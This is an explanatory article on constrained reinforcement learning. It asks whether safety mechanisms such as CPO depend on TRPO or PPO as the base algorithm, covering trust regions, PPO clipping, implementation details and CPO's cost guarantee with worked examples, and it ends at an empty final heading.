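# Does safety-constrained reinforcement learning depend on the base algorithm? PPO, TRPO and their alternatives

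## Constrained reinforcement learning and where a safety mechanism attaches

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safety-constrained reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep a separately measured cost, such as the number of collisions, overdoses or overloaded power lines, under a limit. Most methods add a safety mechanism to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, usually Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO, 2015) or Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, 2017). Papers often suggest that the mechanism would work equally well on a different base algorithm. Whether it would depends on what the mechanism uses from the base algorithm and on what counts as working.

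*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that includes a standard test problem. A small robot on a flat floor, with one motor for turning and one for driving, has to reach a goal position. Each time it does, a new goal appears elsewhere. Circles on the floor mark hazards. The robot can drive through them, so the quickest route to the goal may cross one. The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and for reaching it, and every time step in a hazard adds 1 to the cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so the robot may spend on average up to 2.5% of its time in hazards. The layout changes with each episode so that the robot cannot memorise a route.

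### Policies, returns and critics

A policy π is the rule by which the agent picks its actions: π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The rewards of an episode add up to its return, and J_R(π) stands for the expected return of policy π. Many algorithms multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, which keeps the sum finite when an episode has no fixed end. The value function V^π(s) is the return to expect from state s onwards if the agent follows π. The action-value function Q^π(s,a) is the same quantity if the agent first takes action a and only then follows π. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, defines the advantage as the difference between them:

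A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s).

A positive advantage marks an action as better than what the policy does on average in that state.

Each of these quantities has a counterpart for cost, written J_C, V_C and A_C. Suppose the robot stands at the edge of a hazard and, under its current policy, will spend four more steps in hazards before the episode ends. If steering left first would reduce that to one, steering left has a cost advantage of −3. Algorithms can't compute these values exactly in large problems, so they train a second neural network, the critic, to predict them from experience. Safe methods often train one critic for reward and another for cost.

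On-policy algorithms, such as TRPO and PPO, compute each update only from data that the latest policy gathered. Off-policy algorithms, such as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), also reuse stored data from earlier policies. According to OpenAI's *Part 2*, on-policy policy optimisation tends to be more stable, while off-policy Q-learning, when it works, needs much less data. In safety-constrained training, a fresh on-policy batch directly measures the current policy's cost, which stored data does not. But as Ray and colleagues observe, an agent that discards its data must keep running into hazards to keep learning about them.

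### A separate cost instead of a penalty

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in a book of 1999. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_C(π) is the expected total cost of an episode and d is the limit, here 25. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. In Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, as in much of the theory, J_C is a discounted sum. The robot benchmark uses the plain sum over 1,000 steps.

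Subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the reward for each step in a hazard and running PPO unchanged would be simpler, but it can fail to find the best policy within a cost limit. Suppose, as an invented example, that the robot has only two routes. The straight one has a return of 20 and a cost of 60 per episode, and the detour has a return of 10 and a cost of 10. Under a limit of 25, the best policy takes the straight route in 30% of episodes, for an average cost of 25 and an average return of 13. With the penalty, the straight route scores 20 − 60λ and the detour 10 − 10λ. When λ is below 0.2, always taking the straight route scores highest, which breaks the limit. When λ is higher than that, the detour wins every time and the robot gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. At exactly 0.2, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so the penalized reward doesn't favor the 30%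 mixture over any other.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a stronger version for nonconvex problems, with an example in which no penalty weight recovers the constrained solution. That result carries over to CMDPs only in part. According to Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, a correct weight exists for finite CMDPs, although the optimum may still require a mixture of policies. In practice, nobody knows that weight beforehand. In one of the locomotion tasks that Achiam and colleagues ran, a penalty of 1 led to very high cost, while a penalty of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn reward. Ramirez and colleagues report that it took seven full training runs to reach a target network sparsity by adjusting a penalty. They also object that lowering a penalty weakens a safety requirement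 while looking like routine tuning, whereas raising d from 25 to 40 weakens it openly.

Another method penalises only the excess over the limit. If the penalty is smooth, such as the square of the excess, the solution generally matches the constrained one only as the penalty weight goes to infinity, and *CSPO* (2026) warns that large weights make the gradients noisier and the policies too cautious.

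Fixed penalties can still work well. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to squat without dropping below a minimum height. Plain PPO with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe and capable as their constrained method. But the right penalty weight varied greatly from task to task, and they saw no way to pick it in advance. On a drone task, raising the penalties made PPO's training unstable.

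### Limits on the average and rules for every step

The best policy in the two-route example spends 60 steps in hazards, more than twice the limit, in three episodes out of ten. The policy still counts as safe in the CMDP because the constraint applies to the expected number of hazard steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a toy problem in which each risky move brings one unit of reward and one of damage. When the limit applies to average damage, the damage from the optimal policy varies widely between episodes. When a limit of 5 must hold with probability one, the optimal policy causes exactly 5 units of damage in every episode.

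Some requirements must hold at every step, not just on average. A robot arm may break the first time its torque exceeds the maximum, so the constraint is c(s_t, a_t) ≤ d at every step t. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort seven common formulations into those that bound an expectation and those that must hold with probability one. The stricter group usually achieves more safety and less reward. A limit on total cost can also be written as a limit on each step. For example, the total cost of an episode stays within 25 exactly when no step's cost exceeds what remains of the budget.

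### One iteration of training

Under PPO or TRPO, the hazard robot's training runs in cycles. In each cycle, the current policy first drives the robot for 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. At every step the policy receives the robot's sensor readings and samples an action, the motors execute it, and the simulator returns new readings, a reward and a cost. The algorithm then averages the cost per episode, refits the critics and computes an advantage for every action taken. From these it builds a surrogate, which estimates how a slightly different policy would have performed, using only the old policy's data. Finally, it changes the policy's parameters to improve the surrogate and discards the batch. A run of ten million steps contains about 330 cycles.

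There are four places in this cycle where a safety mechanism can attach.

A safety mechanism can change the environment. For example, the designer might add the remaining cost budget to the robot's sensor readings, starting at 25 and falling by one with each step in a hazard, and cut the reward once the budget is gone. This leaves an ordinary problem without constraints, so the base algorithm itself doesn't have to change, although it does have to learn well from the altered rewards.

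A safety mechanism can change the objective. The usual form replaces the reward r with r − λc, as *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) does, and during training raises λ when the measured cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that for any fixed λ this is an ordinary decision problem that standard algorithms can solve. Adjusting λ also requires a reasonably current estimate of J_C(π), which an on-policy batch already contains but an off-policy method has to get from a critic or extra episodes.

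A safety mechanism can change the update step. Achiam and colleagues compute each new policy by improving the reward surrogate subject to two constraints: the cost surrogate must stay under the limit, and the new policy must stay close to the old one as measured by KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The safety mechanism and the base algorithm share parts in this method. The surrogates assume data from the current policy and are accurate only near it, so the bound on the step also helps enforce the cost limit.

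A safety mechanism can also intervene between the policy and the motors. An action filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks dangerous. Kushwaha and colleagues describe such filters as a layer on top of any standard algorithm. The filter relies on a model of the robot's dynamics, a known set of safe states, or a human supervisor, none of which comes from the base algorithm. The filter still affects the base algorithm, because its data include actions that the policy did not choose.

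These categories overlap somewhat. A fixed penalty could count as a new objective or a new environment, and some methods attach at two places.

### Guarantees for updates, for the end of training and for single steps

Theorems about safe reinforcement learning guarantee quite different things. A guarantee for each update bounds the expected cost of every new policy that training produces. Achiam and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind, but it allows the cost to exceed the limit d by up to an amount that grows with the size of the policy step. Wachi and colleagues list Achiam's method as having no safety guarantee during or after training, presumably because the cost can still exceed d.

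A guarantee at convergence applies only to the policy that training converges to. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* gives conditions under which its training process converges to a policy that respects the limit. The robot may drive through any number of hazards before then, and the guarantee does not cover a run that stops early.

Guarantees for each time step usually come from action filters, which rule out unsafe actions from the first episode onwards. These guarantees are the strongest in theory, but they are only as good as the model or safe set the filter relies on. They also depend least on the base algorithm, since a sound filter blocks an unsafe action whether it came from PPO, SAC or a random policy.

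### Three senses of "depends on the base algorithm"

The safety guarantee depends on the base algorithm if its proof uses something that another algorithm lacks, such as data from the current policy or a bound on each policy update. We can determine this by reading the proof, without running experiments.

A safety mechanism's theoretical guarantees don't determine its final reward and cost. A mechanism with no theorem behind it may reach similar return and cost on PPO and TRPO, while one whose theorem covers both may do far better on one of them. Comparing the results requires experiments, ideally matched pairs of runs that use the same safety mechanism with different base algorithms.

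Runs that end with similar results can differ in their violations during training, so Ray and colleagues report a cost rate alongside the final return and final cost. This is the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. For the hazard robot, a rate of 0.025 or less means that training episodes stayed within the limit on average. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run alternating between very safe and very dangerous policies can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

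Mestres and colleagues change the update step, and their theorem holds for any base algorithm whose estimates have bounded bias, meaning systematic error. If the initial policy is safe, then with high probability the violation throughout training stays below the sum of the bias of the cost estimate, a term that grows with the square of the bias in the cost gradient, and a sampling error that shrinks as the number of episodes per update rises. Changing the base algorithm therefore keeps the form of the guarantee but can change its strength, which depends on the quality of the estimates. They use PPO on the reward side, where bias affects how close training gets to a solution of the constrained problem but not the bound on violations. They have no tight figures for any of these biases, and their experiments used fewer episodes per update than the theorem requires. The robots still violated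 the constraints less than the theory would have allowed.

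## How TRPO and PPO limit each policy update

TRPO and PPO both limit how far each update can move the policy, because the surrogate objective is accurate only near the policy that gathered its data. Too large a step can ruin a neural network policy, and training may not recover because the ruined policy gathers the next batch of data. To prevent this, TRPO measures how far the policy has moved and limits that distance, while PPO changes the objective so that moving the policy far no longer improves it.

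### Estimating a new policy's return from old data

Let π be the current policy and π′ a candidate to replace it. An identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002 relates their returns exactly:

J_R(π′) = J_R(π) + E_π′[ Σ_t γ^t A^π(s_t, a_t) ].

The expectation runs over episodes in which π′ acts, but the advantages are those of π. The new return is therefore the old return plus whatever π′ gains or loses at each step by departing from π. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) gives a short proof. On average, A^π(s_t, a_t) equals r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t). When we multiply these terms by γ^t and add them up, the value terms of neighbouring steps cancel, leaving the episode's total discounted reward minus V^π(s_0). The total discounted reward averages J_R(π′), and V^π(s_0) averages J_R(π) because both policies start from the same distribution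 of states.

An algorithm can't use the identity directly, since it needs the states that π′ would visit and π′ has not yet driven the robot anywhere. TRPO instead maximises a surrogate that takes its states from the old policy's batch:

L(π′) = J_R(π) + E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ρ_t A^π(s_t, a_t) ], where ρ_t = π′(a_t|s_t) / π(a_t|s_t).

The probability ratio ρ corrects for the change in actions. If the old policy steered left in some state with probability 0.2 and the new one does so with probability 0.3, the ratio is 1.5 and the sample is weighted by that amount. The surrogate does not correct for the change in states, so if the new policy turns into a part of the floor that the old one seldom visited, that region gets almost no weight.

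At π′ = π the surrogate and the true return have the same value and the same gradient, so a sufficiently small step that improves one also improves the other. To find out how small the step must be, imagine two copies of the robot, one under each policy, that share their random numbers and therefore choose the same action in any given state with probability at least 1 − α. Until the copies first disagree, they pass through the same states, and the surrogate accounts correctly for that first disagreement. It goes wrong only when the policies disagree again after the copies have separated. An error thus takes two disagreements, and its size grows with α²:

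|J_R(π′) − L(π′)| ≤ 4γ A_max α² / (1 − γ)².

Here A_max is the largest absolute advantage, and α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state (half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities). Paired runs of the two policies have more chances to separate in longer episodes. With α = 0.01, up to 63% of pairs can have chosen different actions at least once within 100 steps.

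The square of the total variation distance is never larger than the KL divergence, so the bound also holds with the largest KL divergence in place of α². An algorithm could therefore maximise the surrogate minus C times the largest KL divergence, where C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)². This quantity is a lower bound on the new return and equals the old return if the policy does not change, so maximising it can never make the policy worse. For γ = 0.99, however, C is 39,600 times A_max, so the steps would be tiny.

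### The TRPO step

TRPO replaces the penalty with a constraint, which allows larger steps. It maximises the surrogate subject to a mean KL divergence of at most δ, which Schulman and colleagues set to 0.01 in all their experiments. They average the divergence over the visited states because a separate constraint for every state would be impractical. The version with per-state constraints learned somewhat more slowly on the one task small enough to try it, balancing a pole on a cart.

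The proof of steady improvement doesn't cover either of these changes or account for errors in the estimated advantages. Achiam and colleagues later addressed part of this gap with a bound that uses the average divergence. Under this bound, a single exact trust-region update can reduce return by at most √(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's expected advantage. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is about 1,400, so the bound limits the possible loss but is too loose to guarantee much in practice.

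To compute the step, let x be the change in the policy's parameters. For small x, the surrogate rises by roughly gᵀx, where g is its gradient. The KL divergence is zero at x = 0 and so is its slope, which leaves the curvature term ½xᵀHx. The matrix H, known as the Fisher information matrix, holds the second derivatives of the divergence. The problem becomes

maximise gᵀx subject to ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

At the solution, g must be proportional to Hx, so x points along H⁻¹g. The constraint then fixes the length:

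x = √( 2δ / (gᵀH⁻¹g) ) · H⁻¹g.

The direction H⁻¹g is the natural gradient. An ordinary gradient step measures distance in parameters, but the same parameter change can barely affect one policy and transform another. Suppose the robot draws its steering command from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Shifting the mean by Δ changes the policy by a KL divergence of Δ²/(2σ²). A KL radius of 0.01 therefore permits a shift of 0.14 when σ is 1, but only 0.014 when σ is 0.1. The natural gradient adjusts for this difference, and, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, an invertible linear change of parameters doesn't alter its direction.

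H is difficult to store because it is so large. The walking robot's policy in the TRPO experiments had 8,206 parameters, so H would have 67 million entries, and current networks are far larger. TRPO therefore uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves Hx = g approximately using only products of H with a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as one gradient. Schulman and colleagues found ten iterations sufficient. They computed the products on a tenth of the data, which kept the total extra computation close to that of a single gradient.

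The linear and quadratic approximations can be wrong at the full step length, so TRPO ends with a line search. Starting from the full step, it measures the actual surrogate and mean KL divergence on the batch, and shrinks the step until the surrogate has improved and the divergence is within δ. Without the line search, occasional large steps caused performance to collapse. The constraint also mattered. A natural gradient method that used a fixed penalty instead of the KL limit did well on two easier tasks but did not learn to hop or walk forwards, while TRPO learned to do both.

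*Quasi-Newton Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2019) argues that TRPO is a scaled gradient method. A classical trust-region method chooses the direction and length of a step together, and TRPO does not inherit the convergence guarantees of such methods. The objection is fair as a point about optimisation, but it doesn't affect the final check on the divergence, which is the part of TRPO that is useful as a safety mechanism.

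### PPO's clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted the reliability of TRPO from a first-order method. They considered TRPO complicated, and it did not work with networks that include random noise or that share parameters between policy and critic. PPO makes several passes over each batch with an ordinary gradient optimiser, and each sample contributes

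min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where A is the estimated advantage and clip() replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. The usual ε is 0.2, for a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the robot chooses from a few steering commands. In one state, the old policy steered left with probability 0.40, and the critic estimates the advantage of steering left at +2. As training changes that probability, the sample's contribution varies as follows.

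| New probability | Ratio ρ | ρA | Clipped ρ times A | Contribution | Push from this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | upwards |
| 0.40 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | upwards |
| 0.46 | 1.15 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | upwards |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| 0.72 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |

Past a ratio of 1.2, the contribution stays at 2.4 and its gradient is zero, so the sample neither raises nor lowers the probability. Other samples in the batch share the same network, and if their updates raise the probability from 0.56 to 0.72, this sample does nothing to counteract them. It does counteract a change in the wrong direction. At a ratio of 0.7, the minimum selects the unclipped term, whose gradient raises the probability again. For a negative advantage, the gradient is zero below a ratio of 0.8 and lowers the probability above it.

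In 2017, Schulman and colleagues tested this objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. A fixed penalty on the KL divergence averaged at most 0.72. They also tried an adaptive penalty, whose weight doubles when the divergence exceeds 1.5 times a target and halves when it falls below the target divided by 1.5. This reached 0.74. Clipping became the standard form of PPO.

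### Clipping does not enforce a trust region

At the start of each PPO update, all probability ratios equal 1 and no sample is clipped, so the first gradient step is the same as it would be without clipping. Its size depends on the learning rate. In later steps, clipping removes individual samples from the gradient, but the rest of the batch can still move the policy.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019) prove in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that a ratio already outside the range moves further out if the gradient of the whole batch points roughly the same way as the sample's own gradient would without clipping. In a count of a million samples, this condition held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task. Optimisers with momentum, which carry over part of earlier gradients, can also push the ratio further out. Although the nominal upper limit was 1.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on all the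 robot tasks, and on three of these tasks more than 30% of the ratios ended outside the range.

Even keeping the sampled ratios in range would not limit the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Suppose the old policy chose among three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the batch contains only the first action. A new policy with probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0 has a ratio of exactly 1 on that sample, yet its KL divergence from the old policy is infinite, because it never takes an action that the old policy took 30% of the time. Such an extreme shift is unlikely with a large batch, which will usually include the other actions in similar states, but the objective does not rule it out.

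Wang and colleagues propose a version called Truly PPO, which penalises the KL divergence between the old and new policies at a sampled state once it exceeds a threshold and the policy change has improved the objective for that sample. The penalty pushes the new policy back towards the old one, which clipping doesn't do. Truly PPO reached a set reward on the Walker2d task in 244,000 steps, compared with 454,000 for PPO, and on Hopper in 166,000, compared with 267,000. They also prove that the exact maximiser of their objective never lowers the return, but the proof requires the same enormous coefficient C as the TRPO theory and the largest divergence over all states. Their experiments used a coefficient of 5, so the proof doesn't apply to the algorithm they ran.

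*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion. The ratios can grow without bound as the passes over a batch continue, and even when a suitable number of passes and a falling learning rate keep them bounded, the total variation distance is not effectively bounded. The paper proposes dropping clipping and stopping the passes once the ratios are too far from 1.

Many PPO implementations already stop early based on a different measure, the mean KL divergence between the old and new policies. *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page in OpenAI's Spinning Up documentation, notes that clipping can still leave the new policy too far from the old one. OpenAI's code therefore stops taking gradient steps on a batch when the divergence passes a threshold, and the page gives 0.01 or 0.05 as usual values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends tracking the divergence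 alongside clipping to catch destructive changes. However, early stopping is weaker than TRPO's line search because it keeps the step that crossed the threshold, whereas the line search rejects an oversized step before the policy adopts it.

The name PPO covers both versions, which matters when reading the safety literature. The PPO that Ray and colleagues used for Safety Gym was based on OpenAI's code and included early stopping, so they compared PPO and TRPO when both were monitoring the KL divergence. We cannot infer from this comparison how a safety mechanism would perform on PPO with clipping alone.

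### How much of PPO's lead came from the code

PPO soon had a reputation for learning better than TRPO, and most people credited the clipped objective. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* by examining the code. They found nine additions in the standard PPO implementation that the PPO paper barely described or left out, and that the TRPO baselines lacked. These additions, hardly any of which are specific to PPO, included rescaling and clipping the rewards, normalising the robot's observations, lowering the learning rate during training, initialising the networks in a particular way and clipping the changes in the critic's predictions.

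They then separated the algorithm from the additions by training PPO and TRPO both with and without them. They tuned the settings of each version by grid search and trained at least 80 agents for each figure. The average rewards were:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO, core algorithm only | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO, core algorithm only | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
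| TRPO, with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

In the usual comparison, standard PPO outscores plain TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without the code additions, PPO trails plain TRPO by 56 points on Walker2d and leads by only 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. By this measure, the additions account for all of PPO's lead on Walker2d, about four fifths of it on Hopper and three fifths on Humanoid. When both algorithms have the additions, TRPO beats PPO by 224 points on Humanoid.

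Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once the additions are held fixed. That seems too strong, since 224 points is more than a fifth of the best Humanoid score. The additions do usually seem to matter more than the algorithm, but which algorithm scores higher seems to depend on the task and the code. Wang and colleagues, for example, attribute TRPO's poor results on Humanoid to inaccurate second-order optimisation, but the improved TRPO did well on the same task, so that explanation is doubtful, or at least incomplete.

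Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO without clipping. It did nearly as well as standard PPO on Hopper and slightly better on Humanoid, but scored 425 points lower on Walker2d. Learning rates probably explain much of why these results differ from the 2017 experiments and from those of Wang and colleagues, who saw training fail on every task when they removed clipping. In the grid search of Engstrom and colleagues, the best policy learning rates without clipping were five to eight times lower than those for standard PPO, while the 2017 comparison kept the learning rate fixed. Policy updates still have to be kept small without clipping, and a low learning rate can apparently help do this.

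Their measurements of the KL divergence on Humanoid fit this explanation. The ratios went outside the clipping range in all the PPO runs, yet in well-tuned runs the mean divergence stayed within about 0.07, the limit that TRPO used. The additions also affected how the divergence changed during training. It rose gradually in the core version of PPO, but in the standard version it peaked halfway through and then fell. PPO can thus stay inside a trust region in practice, but this depends on tuning, and a new task or an added cost term may need different settings.

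When a safe algorithm has both a PPO version and a TRPO version, a difference in their results may not come from PPO's clipping or TRPO's KL constraint. Some of the added implementation details could even interfere with a safety mechanism. For example, if the mechanism subtracts a cost penalty from the reward, an implementation that clips rewards at −10 would treat a penalty of 50 like a penalty of 10.

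### Why constrained training uses these methods

A constrained algorithm can estimate the current policy's cost directly from a fresh batch, with some noise but no systematic error. In the two-route example from the previous section, where the robot takes the straight route in 30% of episodes, the average of 30 episodes would typically miss the true cost of 25 by about 4. The algorithm also has to predict the cost of the policy it is about to adopt, which is harder. Achiam and colleagues point out that checking a candidate policy against the cost limit exactly would require off-policy evaluation, which is known to be difficult. They instead use a surrogate because they can estimate it from the current policy's samples alone.

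Too large a step makes the reward and cost surrogates equally unreliable. An error in the reward surrogate loses the robot some return, which later batches can correct, but an error in the cost surrogate can cause collisions before the next batch reveals it.

The same theory also applies to costs. The performance-difference identity doesn't require the summed quantity to be a reward, so replacing reward advantages with cost advantages gives the exact change in expected cost. The coupling argument bounds the surrogate's error in both directions, which matters because the surrogate may overestimate reward or underestimate cost. A single limit on the KL divergence controls both errors, and Achiam and colleagues derive their method's cost guarantee from it.

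TRPO meets the requirements of these arguments, apart from the approximations already described. PPO also uses fresh samples, but it reliably limits the step only if the implementation checks the divergence or the tuning happens to keep it small. A proof that assumes a trust region therefore doesn't automatically apply to PPO, even though people regard PPO as a simpler TRPO.

Other reasons for the choice have little to do with safety. Achiam and colleagues cite the strong record of trust-region methods in ordinary reinforcement learning as well as the new guarantee. PPO requires changing only a few lines of a basic policy-gradient program, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) lists it among the most popular on-policy algorithms. Ray and colleagues used TRPO and PPO as the only base algorithms in their benchmark and offered the results as baselines for future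 work, so it was natural for later authors to start with the same two. Good code and comparable baselines are sensible reasons to pick a method, but they don't show that a safety mechanism would fail on another one.

### The price of discarding data

TRPO uses each batch of data for one policy update and then discards it. PPO passes over each batch several times, often ten, before discarding it. In the 2015 TRPO experiments, training for the hopping and walking robots took 200 updates each, with a million steps of data per update.

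Wang and colleagues measured how many steps several algorithms needed to reach a set reward. On Humanoid, PPO took 7.2 million and TRPO 6.5 million, while the off-policy algorithm SAC took 343,000. However, SAC needed more steps than PPO on Walker2d and never reached the target on Swimmer. It was also much slower to compute, taking 72 hours for 20 million steps of Humanoid, compared with 2 hours for the PPO variants. In a simulator, a user might reasonably prefer a method that needs more steps but less computing time. On a physical robot, though, each step risks an accident. If both algorithms took unsafe steps at a rate of 0.025 per step, the highest average allowed for the hazard robot, 7.2 million steps would include about 180,000 unsafe ones, and 343,000 steps would include fewer than 9,000.

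The agent has to keep running into hazards to learn about them, which becomes a problem once it is safe. The cost critic retains some of what it learned earlier, but the algorithm keeps refitting it to batches in which every cost is zero. The reward still favours the straight route, so the policy may drift back towards the hazards until it hits them again and the cost signal returns.

Rare events make this worse. If accidents are independent and happen once in 100,000 steps on average, about three quarters of 30,000-step batches will contain none. An off-policy algorithm can store the few recorded accidents in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, whereas TRPO and PPO can learn only from accidents in the current batch.

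## Constrained policy optimisation and its guarantee

Achiam and colleagues built Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO, 2017) by adding a cost constraint to TRPO's update. Each update solves this problem:

maximise E[A_R(s,a)] subject to J_C(π) + E[A_C(s,a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and mean KL divergence ≤ δ.

In both expectations, the states come from the current policy π and the actions from the candidate π′. J_C(π) is the cost measured on the latest batch, and the cost-advantage term predicts how much the candidate would raise or lower it.

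### One update, step by step

Solving this problem exactly for a neural network policy is impractical, so CPO uses TRPO's approximations. For a small parameter change x, it treats both surrogates as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic:

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here g and H are the reward gradient and the Fisher matrix, as in TRPO, and b is the gradient of the cost surrogate. The number c = J_C(π) − d is the current excess over the cost limit, which is negative when the policy is safe. If the policy had only two parameters, the KL limit would be an ellipse around the current policy, and the cost limit would be a straight line that may cut across the ellipse.

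CPO then solves the dual problem, which has only two unknowns however large the network is: a price λ on cost and a price κ on KL divergence. The step follows from them:

x = (1/κ) · H⁻¹(g − λb).

This is a natural gradient step on reward minus λ times cost. If the plain TRPO step already respects the cost limit, λ is zero. Otherwise, with a single cost, both prices have a closed form. Writing q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b,

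κ = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s) ) and λ = (r + κc)/s.

CPO computes H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b by the conjugate gradient method, so it needs one more solve than TRPO. It computes λ from scratch at every update.

An invented example has two parameters scaled so that H is the identity, a reward gradient of (100, 0), a cost gradient of (60, 80), a cost limit of 25 and δ = 0.01. The trust region is a circle of radius 0.141. A TRPO step would raise the return by 14.1 and the cost by 8.5. CPO's step depends on the current cost.

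| Current cost | Price λ | Predicted change in return | Predicted new cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +14.1 | 18.5 |
| 24 | 0.54 | +11.9 | 25 |
| 35 | 1.4 | +2.0 | 25 |
| 45 | none (recovery) | −8.5 | 30.9 |

In the last row, no step within the circle lowers the cost by more than 14.1, so CPO can't get from 45 to 25 in one update. It then takes a recovery step, x = −√(2δ/s) · H⁻¹b, which is a TRPO step that minimises cost and ignores reward.

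Each CPO update ends with TRPO's line search, extended to the cost. The search shrinks the step until the sample estimates of both the cost surrogate and the KL divergence satisfy their constraints.

Several of these steps would be hard to carry over to PPO. The formulas for λ and κ depend on the ellipse, and clipping does not define a region. PPO therefore can't calculate how far the cost could fall in one update, which is how CPO decides when to recover. The recovery step is easy to imitate by running PPO with negative cost as the reward. PPO can also use the cost surrogate, which needs fresh data but no Fisher matrix, and *CSPO* uses a clipped version of it. SAC doesn't have a fresh batch, so it would have to estimate both c and the surrogate in some other way.

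### The guarantee and a worked example

If the new policy solves the original problem exactly, its true cost satisfies

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage.

The proof bounds the error from ignoring the change in visited states. Achiam and colleagues show that the discounted visit frequencies of the two policies differ in total by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times their mean total variation distance. Since the new policy's expected cost advantage is at most ε_C in any state, the cost surrogate is off by at most 2γε_C/(1 − γ)² times this mean distance. A standard inequality limits the mean distance to √(δ/2) when the mean KL divergence is at most δ. The predicted cost is at most d by construction, and adding the largest possible error to d gives the bound.

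With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier of ε_C is about 1,400, the same as in TRPO's bound on lost return, so ε_C = 1 gives a slack of about 1,400. But if each step costs at most 1, discounted cost can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 under any policy, so even a robot that stayed in a hazard forever would satisfy the bound. ε_C = 1 is not a pessimistic choice, because it means that following the new policy for one action and the old one afterwards never changes the expected cost, from any state, by more than the cost of one step in a hazard. With a discounted limit of 25, the bound rules out no policy until ε_C falls below about 0.054. The 2017 experiments used cost limits between 0.1 and 10 and γ = 0.995, which raises the multiplier of ε_C to about 5,600.

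Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that keeps every policy's cost within the limit d by subtracting the worst-case error from d in advance, but it is far too slow to be practical. If the robot's discounted cost is 5 below the limit and the surrogate predicts no change, the same γ and ε_C allow a KL divergence of at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, about 78,000 times smaller than δ. CPO omits this safety margin so that it can take steps of a useful size.

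The slack the bound allows above d goes to zero with δ, typically faster than √δ, because ε_C also shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one. Violations do not accumulate across updates, because the bound is again d plus this slack at each update that has a feasible solution, whatever happened earlier.

However, the guarantee assumes no error in the estimated costs and advantages, as Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. It covers only expected cost, and it does not apply to recovery steps, where the corresponding bound starts from the current cost, which already exceeds d, instead of from d. The slack also becomes infinite as γ approaches 1, so the bound places no limit on the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode, which the hazard-robot benchmark measures.

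The proof doesn't depend on how CPO finds the new policy. Any algorithm gets the same bound if its new policy has a predicted cost of at most d and a mean KL divergence of at most δ from the old one. TRPO's machinery is one way to meet both conditions. PPO would also qualify if it checked them after each update and undid the updates that failed, but clipping and early stopping alone are not enough.

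### The 2017 comparison with a learned multiplier

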